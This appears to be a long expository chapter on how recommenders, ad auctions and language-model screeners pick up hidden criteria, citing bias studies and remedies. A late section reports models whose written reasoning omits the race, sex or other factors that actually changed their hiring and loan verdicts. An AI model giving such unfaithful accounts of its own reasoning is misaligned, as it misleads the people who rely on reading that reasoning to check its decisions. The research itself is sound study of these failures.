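An older remedy was to learn only from comparisons. When a user skips the first result and clicks on the third, that suggests they prefer the third to the first. But such comparisons can only count against the displayed order, since a user who clicks on the first result has skipped nothing. Joachims and colleagues note that rankers trained on them tend to reverse the displayed order unless further rules prevent it.

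### Exposure bias

Exposure bias arises because users can't respond to items that the system never shows them. This is a form of the selective labels problem, and weighting clicks can't correct it for items that have none. Many systems also treat every missing click as a sign of disinterest, so a song the user never saw enters the training data as one they rejected.

The direct remedy is again to show some items at random. This does much less harm than it does in lending, since a dull video wastes a few seconds while a default can ruin a borrower. But Kang, Lian and colleagues (2025) point out in *BPL* that random recommendations inevitably make users less satisfied, so companies collect little such data.

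Random exposure is also slow when the catalogue is large. Suppose a video site has a million visits a day and 100,000 videos that it has never recommended, and it fills one slot per visit with one of those videos at random. Each video appears 300 times a month. If 20% of visitors notice the slot and 5% of those like the video, it gets three clicks.

### Popularity bias

Suppose two items are equally good, each relevant to half of the people who see it, and a coin toss decides which goes on top. After 1,000 users, the top item has about 400 clicks and the other about 100. A system that treats past clicks as evidence of quality will then recommend the top item to people who have seen neither. This popularity bias makes the number of earlier clicks a hidden criterion. Islam says such models use popularity as a proxy for relevance, so they overestimate popular items and underestimate good items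 with few clicks.

Some model designs strengthen the effect. Many recommenders represent each user and item as a list of numbers and recommend items whose numbers resemble the user's. A graph neural network calculates these numbers by repeatedly mixing each user's numbers with those of the items they clicked on, and each item's numbers with those of the users who clicked on it. An item with thousands of clicks is mixed into thousands of users' numbers, so after a few rounds many users' numbers have moved closer to the item's, including those of people who never clicked on it.

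Popular items are often popular because they are good, so penalising them all would be a mistake. Islam's correction estimates how much each past click was due to the item's general popularity rather than the user's history, and subtracts only that part from the final scores. In tests on three datasets, the correction improved recommendations of both popular and niche items. This suggests the original system had been recommending popular items too often and to the wrong people.

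In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue that exposure would remain very uneven even if a system predicted exactly how much each user would value each item. If one item is relevant to 50% of users and another to 49%, an accurate ranking can put the first where 80% of people see it and the second where only 20% do, so a difference of one percentage point in relevance becomes a fourfold difference in audience. In such a case, the layout of the page matters more than the quality of the predictions to a musician or a shop that depends on being found.

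### What repeated retraining does to choices

A recommender that a company retrains on its own users' clicks is in a feedback loop of the kind that arises in lending and policing. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 artificial users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user picked one new item, the one with the highest value of

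(what the user knows of its worth) × (rank in the recommendations)^(−0.8)

By this formula, an item in tenth place has to look about six times as attractive as the item in first place to be chosen. New items kept arriving, and the researchers mixed them in with the recommendations.

The researchers compared four common types of recommender with two benchmarks, a system that recommended at random and an ideal system that knew each user's true tastes. In one version of the experiment, they trained each recommender once, halfway through 100 steps. In the other, they first trained it after ten steps and retrained it at every later step, using all the choices made so far.

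To measure how alike people's choices became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two people with ten items each and five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. People with the same tastes should find the same things, so the researchers counted only similarity beyond what the same users would have shown with ideal recommendations.

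After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every system except the random one made choices more similar than ideal, and the excess kept growing without a corresponding gain in how much users valued their choices. Across the whole population, recommending the most popular items had the strongest effect, and content filtering, which matches the attributes of items to a user's profile, had the weakest.

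The losses were uneven. Users who got less value from their choices also tended to make choices that were too similar to their nearest neighbour's. This is a correlation, and unusual tastes that the system represents badly could cause both. In either case, an average over all users would hide the problem.

The simulated users knew roughly 98% of an item's worth before choosing it, so they had little to learn from recommendations. The recommendations affected them mostly by moving items up and down the list. Real users often know far less, and a good recommender can help them more. The simulation is therefore good evidence of the direction of the loop, but not of how large the effect is on any actual platform.

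De Pasquale and colleagues describe another loop that affects whole groups of users. If a system predicts a group's tastes poorly, the group's members get worse recommendations and use the system less, which leaves it with fewer of their clicks to learn from. Creators also move towards the topics and formats that already attract clicks. This changes which songs and articles are available, and reweighting old clicks cannot recover the ones that were never made.

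### Why the usual tests miss the problem

The standard way to test a recommender is to hide some of the recorded clicks and see whether it can predict them. Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours systems resembling the one that produced the records. A film site that recommends by comparing users with one another will generate data that favours that method, and researchers who use the data to compare methods may conclude that it is the best.

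Kang and colleagues measured the resulting conflict on three datasets that included ratings of randomly shown items. A conventionally trained model predicted ratings well for items users had come across ordinarily, but poorly for the random ones. A model corrected for bias did the opposite. Their method combines the two and did well on both kinds of item. It relies on the conventional model for items similar to those users had already rated, and on its own gradually refined predictions for other items.

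A company needs both tests. The first measures how well a model predicts what people will do next on the existing site, which is closely tied to revenue. The second measures accuracy on random items, which shows whether the model could predict what people want if the site showed them something else. A company that uses only the first test will reject the corrected model.

Few researchers have checked whether corrections for bias survive retraining, so most claims that a method removes bias from a recommender apply only to its initial use. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies had used fixed data without updating the model. Its own search began with 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy over repeated rounds or on live users. More than half of those 24 measured only performance,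 such as the number of clicks. The paper also cites simulations in which a remedy that worked at first failed after many rounds.

### How an advert finds its audience

Advertising gives outsiders an unusual chance to study a recommender, because anyone can buy an advert and see who received it. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses a target audience and a budget, and the platform decides which members of that audience see the advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the auction that its owner, Meta, runs each time it has space to fill. The advert with the highest total value wins:

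total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Film recommenders rank films using the same kind of learned score, which in job advertising determines who hears about a job.

An auction can turn a modest difference in predicted click rates into complete exclusion. Suppose a logging company bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, showing the advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best competing advert is always worth 1.5 cents, the company wins every auction for men and none for women. Yet if the predictions were right and equal numbers of men and women had seen the advert, a third of the clicks would have come from women.

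In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on adverts to test how the platform delivered them. They advertised eleven kinds of job, from lumberjack to lawyer, using five pictures for each: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man, a white woman, and one with nobody in it. All the adverts ran for the same 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy, so they faced the same competition. Any difference in who saw them had to come from how the platform handled their content.

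More than 90% of the audience for the lumber jobs were men and more than 70% were white. For janitor jobs, more than 65% were women and more than 75% were Black. In the most extreme case, the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female. The researchers also advertised housing in North Carolina, and the share of Black users in the audience ranged from about 51% to more than 72%, depending on the advert.

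To test whether Facebook was only responding to the people who clicked, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them almost completely transparent. Users saw a white square, but the file still contained the image. Among all US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for the "male" pictures and about 45% for the "female" ones, nearly the same split as for visible versions of the pictures. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so a program must have classified the images and used the result to choose the audience.

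Another experiment supports this. Adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics reached very different audiences from the start. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women in the two audiences reversed within an hour. Click rates did not change significantly.

These experiments trace the criterion to the platform's prediction of relevance, but they don't show how it arose. Facebook said that it used the past performance of adverts to find interested users, so old clicks are a likely source, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. The study covers only the researchers' own adverts, and it didn't measure how many people in each group wanted the jobs.

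### A skew that came from prices

A similar result can have a different cause. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries offering information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They aimed it at all adults, but more than 20% more men than women saw it. The gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 54. Among people aged 35 to 44, Facebook showed the advert about 412,000 times to men and 284,000 times to women.

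Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, at an average rate of 0.167% against 0.131%, so the gap doesn't seem to come from the system learning that women ignore such adverts. A shortage of women on the platform doesn't explain it either, since women made up 54% of Facebook's American users and were more active than men. Lambrecht and Tucker also tested whether the system had absorbed local attitudes by comparing countries on women's education, employment and legal equality, and found no significant relation with the gap.

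The remaining explanation was price. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, particularly younger ones, partly because women make many household purchases. Data from an online retailer showed that women were more likely than men to buy after clicking on an advert. A system that tries to get the most views for a limited budget will therefore show the advert to more men, because their views are cheaper. The published version of *Algorithmic Bias?* calls this crowding out. A small price difference can be enough. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, reaching women cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more, at around 12 cents per click for both sexes.

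Lambrecht and Tucker reached this explanation by ruling out others and collecting prices separately, so they did not show directly that changing the price changes the audience. Ali and colleagues supply some of that evidence. They ran identical adverts with different budgets, and the audience went from more than 55% men at the lowest budgets to less than 45% at the highest. An advertiser with more money can win more expensive auctions. Price can't explain their results for job adverts, though, because those adverts had equal budgets and differed only in content.

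The STEM case is unusual among hidden criteria because it requires no biased label or proxy. Someone who read the platform's code would find an instruction to spend the advertiser's money efficiently. The preference for men appears only when the platform follows that instruction while competing against bids from cosmetics firms and clothes shops that have nothing to do with the job advert.

The advertiser couldn't easily correct this imbalance either. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so that both would see the advert equally often. The platform refused because US law forbids targeting an employment advert at one sex. The ban on targeting by sex therefore blocked the simplest way to give women equal access.

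### Regulators and Meta's repair

Complaints about how Facebook delivers job adverts have since reached European equality bodies. Global Witness, a campaign group, advertised real jobs without choosing an audience by sex. Men made up 96% of those who saw an advert for mechanics, and women 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses. A Dutch women's rights foundation working with Global Witness brought a case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which found in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated indirectly (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). According to Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The French Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025,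 which Meta rejected (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

In the United States, Meta agreed in a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice to change how it delivers housing adverts, and it later extended the change to jobs and credit. Its Variance Reduction System compares the people who receive an advert with those who could have received it:

variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share of group g − delivered share of group g|

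Shares are measured in impressions, meaning single displays of an advert. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions but the advert goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to close the gap. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance has to stay below 10% for 91.7% of adverts when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

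This approach acts on the outcome rather than its cause, so it can counter both skewed predictions and unequal prices. It also shows that a platform can use proxies to reduce a disparity. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes to measure the variance. The component that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the user, but not their race or sex, so it has to find under-served groups through patterns in the summary that correlate with group membership.

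Imana and colleagues criticise the target because a platform can meet it without reaching any more women. Suppose half the eligible audience for an advert for a flat are women, and the advert reaches 200 men and 100 women once each, a variance of about 17%. The platform can bring that to zero by dropping 100 of the men or by showing the advert to the same 100 women a second time.

They also ran pairs of identical adverts, one with Meta's system and one without. The system reduced variance, but adverts reached fewer different people for the same money, and advertisers bore the extra cost. An alternative that divided the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. The loss therefore comes from Meta's design, and equal delivery does not require it. The official reviewer could not have discovered the loss, because Meta gives the reviewer figures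 on impressions but not on costs.

### Whether a recommender only reflects its users' tastes

Companies and their defenders often reply that a recommender merely gives people what they want, and they are partly right. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for the country music advert, 13% white for the hip-hop advert and 45% white for a neutral list. If musical tastes differ on average between racial groups, a useful recommender should deliver these adverts to different audiences, and people who miss one list of albums lose little.

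Users' tastes do not fully explain what a recommender shows them, because the same tastes can produce different recommendations. In the two-item example, users' preferences never change, and whichever item starts on top stays there. Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed and found that what people consumed depended on the type of recommender and how often it was retrained. In the STEM campaign, women showed more interest than men but received fewer adverts.

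Even when groups differ in the way the system predicts, the system can exaggerate the difference, as the auction did in the logging example. A woman who wants to be a lumberjack loses her chance to apply because of the average behaviour of other women.

Clicks may not measure what people want. De Pasquale and colleagues note that most recommenders are designed mainly to increase engagement, which includes clicks, shares and time spent. Suppose 100 users see each of two posts. Thirty click on the first, but only 6 of them are glad they did. Twenty click on the second and 16 are glad, so the second post satisfies more people despite getting fewer clicks.

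Correcting for exposure can't repair this, because it only recovers how often people click on what they see. The label has to change, for instance to what users say in later surveys about whether a recommendation was worth their time. Such answers are much scarcer than clicks and arrive later, and De Pasquale and colleagues cite both as reasons why systems that aim for long-term satisfaction are hard to build. Surveys also have selective labels, since the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

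## How language models bring associations from text into screening

An employer with no records of its own can still screen by precedent if it uses a language model. Someone writes a prompt such as "Rate this candidate from 1 to 10", adds a résumé and gets a score. The model's developer trained it to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and in much of that text people describe and judge one another. This kind of filter uses that text as its precedent data, rather than the employer's own decisions.

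Given a prompt, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word. If t is the applicant's text, v(t) is the prompt with t inserted, and x is a possible answer such as "yes" or "8", the verdict depends on

P(x | v(t))

Every word in the prompt can change the probability of a given answer, so the employer supplies hundreds of features without choosing them, including the applicant's name, college and phrasing. After the initial training on text, developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers (human feedback), which changes some associations more than others.

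### The word-embedding association test

Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) calculated from the words that appear near it. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted a psychological test that infers people's associations from their reaction times. Their version takes two sets of target words, such as typical European-American and African-American first names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each name it calculates

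association = average similarity to the pleasant words − average similarity to the unpleasant words

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The effect size is the difference between the two sets' average associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the names. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) describes a permutation test that then shuffles the names between the sets and recalculates the difference to check whether chance could explain it.

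Word embeddings trained on sources such as Wikipedia and Google News consistently reproduced biases psychologists had measured in people, according to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018). *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used larger word lists and again found European-American names closer to pleasant words, but found no clear difference of this kind between men's and women's names. These tests show that ordinary text carries such associations. They can't show whether the associations would change a screening decision, because embeddings don't make decisions.

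### Dialect prejudice

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how dialect affects language models' judgments about people. They borrowed a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They put tweets in African American English and in standard English into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy". One of their datasets paired 2,019 tweets with standard English translations, so that only the dialect differed. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

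When a prompt named African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated people who wrote in African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

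The associations also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides a case on one tweet, so these figures don't predict the size of the effect in practice.

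Human feedback improved only the associations with the group's name. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on such feedback. They scored the adjectives each model associated with African Americans and with their dialect from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people who clean training data or rate answers recognise and remove open racism but seldom notice prejudice against a dialect.

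Later models have the same fault. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone (by 0.77 points on average), how educated the writer seemed (0.69) and hireability (0.31). The difference in hireability was statistically significant in 14 models. Sixteen models also rated the writers as less intelligent. Workplace conventions about written English might partly explain the lower ratings for professional tone, but they cannot justify lower ratings for intelligence.

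The penalty grows when a model compares people directly, as it would in ranking applicants. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them rate the same paired tweets on 12 traits, first separately and then next to each other. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size was 52% larger in the side-by-side test. Labelling each tweet with its dialect often widened the gap further, which the researchers describe as contrary to Hofmann's result. However, Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect, and training a model to describe a group favourably need not change how it rates the group's way of writing.

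### Names on résumés

Most hiring audits use names, and their results look very different. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real American job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. Fourteen models had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a candidate a telephone interview.

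GPT-3.5, from 2023, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, a gap similar to those in field experiments with human recruiters. It also favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 13 models released since then, none significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

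Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in the later stages of model training. This explanation is plausible but untested, and only one model in the comparison dates from before 2024.

The averages also understate how often a name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall, but it gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because the model sometimes favoured the white name and sometimes the Black one, but that does not help an applicant who is rejected because of a name.

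Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps in the same direction that depended on how realistic the task was. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally. The researchers then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description.

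When résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network, the models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can act as a proxy for race in a language model, as it can in a filter trained on an employer's own records.

### Results in the opposite direction

Other recent audits find a disadvantage for women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. The models also recommended job titles, and those for men were slightly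 more often in management.

Besides different names, men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. To separate the effect of these words from that of a person's stated sex, Keita and colleagues gave both sexes the same descriptions in 300 résumés and tested four models. In the ordinary recruiter's role, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models, but in the senior expert's role they did so in only one. The masculine descriptions raised it in every case. Much of the gap therefore came from wording, which an audit that changed only names would not have tested.

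A model's bias also depends on what it is asked to do. A salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay, and the training text reflects a world in which men earn more. The estimate may be fairly accurate as a forecast, but an employer that uses it to set an offer will continue the old gap. As when medical spending is used to measure illness, the problem is using one quantity as a measure of another. An interview decision doesn't require a forecast of pay, so a model can favour women when selecting candidates to interview and men when estimating salaries.

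The wording of a job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested this in six models. Assertive, competitive language lowered female candidates' scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), and cooperative language partly reversed this. Coded language that hints at who doesn't belong lowered non-white candidates' scores much more, with effect sizes from 0.65 to 0.76. These prompts stated the candidate's group outright, and removing that label showed that it was the main cause of the lower scores.

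A preference for one group can be easier to detect when the cut-off is strict. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that one group's names raise them by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the cut-off lets 98% of the other group pass, the favoured group's pass rate is 98.8%, and an auditor will probably miss the difference. If it lets half of the other group pass, the favoured group's rate is 58%. This may partly explain another of Karvonen and Marks's results, in which the gap in the Meta test disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning but returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

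The same model can favour Black names but rate African American English lower. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model in Gao and colleagues' audit, yet in Kondapally and colleagues' tests it rated tweets in African American English as less articulate and less intelligent than their translations. GPT-4o-mini also favoured Black names and rated the dialect lower. The tasks differ, so the sizes of the two effects are not comparable. But an employer that tested either model only with names would conclude that Black applicants had a slight advantage, and would not learn how the model treats applicants who write in the dialect.

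### Preference for text written by a model

Many criteria that language models bring to screening have nothing to do with protected groups. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were in common use and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for measurable aspects of writing quality, the researchers estimated that the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. GPT-4o, at the top of that range, would choose its own about 91% of the time.

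Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting, with ten candidates, five with each kind of summary, competing for four interviews. Candidates whose summaries were written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, than candidates with identical qualifications whose summaries it had not written.

The obvious interpretation is that models recognise and favour their own writing. But when the alternative came from another model, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two explanations using data from an earlier study. Five models had written descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and the same five had then chosen between those descriptions and human ones. Żatuchin modelled how often each chose the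 machine's text as

share = average + effect of the writer + effect of the chooser + γ (only if writer and chooser are the same model)

All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. The estimated extra preference for a model's own text, γ, was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Most of the preference was therefore for model-written text in general, though the data don't rule out an extra preference of a few points for a model's own text.

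The order of the two texts also mattered. In cases that could be checked from the records, the typical model chose by position about 40% of the time, picking the first text in both orders or the second text in both orders. If an employer shows the model each pair of applicants in only one order, position becomes a hidden criterion.

Even if every applicant uses a language model, the choice of model can affect how their applications are scored. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 models wrote cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of them scored the letters. The evaluators largely gave their highest scores to letters from the same models. Two small models that run on an applicant's own computer got the lowest scores once the CV was included.

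Showing the CV along with the letter cut the best writer's advantage from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. In the worst pairing, where strong candidates used a small local model and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, the mismatch pushed about two of 25 strong candidates out of the top half. A similar number lost their place even when everyone used the same model, because a letter can change any close ranking. Pagan and colleagues worry most about applicants who can't pay for a better model, though free versions of commercial chatbots make this less of a barrier than they assume in their experiment.

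They traced the preferences to measurable features of the text, above all to how closely a letter matched the wording of the job advertisement. In ordinary hiring this could be a sensible criterion, since a close match suggests that the applicant has read the advertisement. Here software wrote every letter from the same facts, so differences in the match reflected only which software the applicant had used.

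A candidate's opinions can also affect how a language model ranks them. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared résumés that differed only in their attitude to AI. Most of the models it tested ranked the sceptical version below versions that expressed trust in AI, were neutral or didn't mention it. The sceptical text was professional and stressed verification and human oversight, which many employers would welcome.

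### What a model's written reasons leave out

Employers may not be able to detect improper criteria by reading the reasoning a language model writes before its verdict. Karvonen and Marks examined this reasoning in cases where they already knew that race or sex had changed the results. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of either attribute. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and none of the explanations acknowledged the signal's influence.

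*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for criteria that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasons, and applies the method to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model processes 30 sample cases and proposes properties that might affect the decisions. For each property, software then creates two versions of each case, one with more of the property and one with less. A property counts as an unstated criterion if it has a statistically significant effect on the verdicts and the tested model gives it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the verdict flipped.

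In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, but religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed. In one pair, the same debt-to-income ratio was a serious obstacle in the reasoning for one applicant but was outweighed by good credit in the reasoning for the other. The method also found criteria that the researchers had not specified in advance. Gemma 3 27B approved formally worded loan applications 4.4 points more often, and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a software job with no language requirement in its description.

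These results don't show how often models omit their criteria, because the method discards any that they regularly state. Many other properties, including international experience and how near the applicant lived, changed the verdicts and did appear in the reasoning. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related property in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But a model may mention a property without accurately reporting its effect. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details in its reasoning as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and only a paired test could show whether that was true.

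The problem also occurs outside decisions about people. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reviewed 1,040 answers in which a misleading feature of the prompt, such as a suggested answer, had biased the reasoning. The explanations almost never mentioned that feature. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable for problems that a model can solve only by working through the steps. Most résumés, however, contain enough strengths and weaknesses to support a plausible case for either accepting or rejecting the candidate.

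### Instructions, votes and internal edits

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. All their results for realistic prompts include these instructions, so the gaps of up to 12 points remained even though the models had been told not to discriminate.

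Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary, which had an uneven effect on the models' preference for model-written text. They also tried a majority vote among the screening model and two much smaller models that had little or no such preference.

| Preference for own text over human text | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
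| Instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote appears to work best, but arithmetic explains much of its success. Suppose that two coin tosses replaced the small models. If the large model picks its own text with probability p, the majority picks it with probability

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

Outvoting a model at random halves any preference it has, so GPT-4o's 82% would fall to 41% without any improvement in its judgement. It also weakens the model's ability to tell a good summary from a poor one. Before adopting a panel that works this way, an employer should therefore check whether it still selects the better candidates.

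Further training has had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given its standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap between the two dialects' scores shrank for about half of the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long vector of numbers. The researchers ran the model on texts about Black and white people, averaged the vectors for each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. If v is a vector, u the direction (scaled to length 1) and b the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit replaces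 v with

v − (v·u − b) · u

The term v·u measures how far the vector v lies along the direction u. After the edit, every vector has the value b along u, whatever the name on the résumé, and the rest of the vector is unchanged.

In four models whose internals the researchers could access, the edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the résumés that mentioned colleges, where deleting names could not have removed the gaps, even though the researchers had found the direction using names and explicit descriptions. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3.

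An employer that only sends prompts to a company's model can't make this edit. The edit also requires someone to name the unwanted attribute and collect examples of it, so removing race and sex doesn't remove any bias related to formal wording or scepticism towards AI.

An employer can have a language model score applications on specific criteria, as Isley and colleagues did with a fixed list of measures. A narrow question about work experience gives the model less scope to use its other associations than "Rate this candidate" does, but the employer would still need to test each score for the effects of dialect and writing style.

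## How a filter passes its criteria to models trained on what it selects

Developers of language models filter the text they collect before training on it, because much of the web consists of repeated boilerplate, code, pornography and abuse. These filters sort pages, but their criteria can still affect people. A language model learns from the text they let through, and an employer may then use that model to score résumés.

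Developers also use models to select examples for later stages of training. A model can then pass on a preference that no reader would find in any of the examples it selected.

### Borrowed labels for text quality

Nobody has graded billions of web pages, so developers use a text's source as a substitute for a grade. They label text from sources they admire 1 and random web pages 0, then train a classifier to tell the two apart. Pages that score high go into the language model's training data.

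OpenAI used a filter of this kind for GPT-3 in 2020. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. Their admired sources were Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The ordinary pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The classifier was a logistic regression that used only short sequences of words as features, and it was correct about 92% of the time.

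With equal amounts of text from both sides, the best possible score for a text x is

f*(x) = P(x | admired) / [P(x | admired) + P(x | web)]

If a kind of text makes up 2% of the admired sources and 0.5% of the web, it scores 0.8. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the admired sources and 0.4% of the web scores 0.2, however accurate or well written it is. The label records where a text came from, but developers use it as a measure of quality, much as the health-care system used spending as a measure of illness. Part of the label comes from Reddit users' votes on links, which they cast without knowing that the votes would help define good prose for a language model.

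### How the filter scored school newspapers

To find out whose writing such a filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues collected texts of one type from many places: 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which they matched to census data. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

The researchers then estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant, using 968 of the schools. The average score rose by about one percentage point when home values doubled, when the school was four times as large, when the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, or when the share of people living in urban areas was 14 points higher. Each effect is small, but together they can produce a larger difference. By the published coefficients, a school in an entirely urban county where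 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 13 points higher than a school of the same size in an entirely rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

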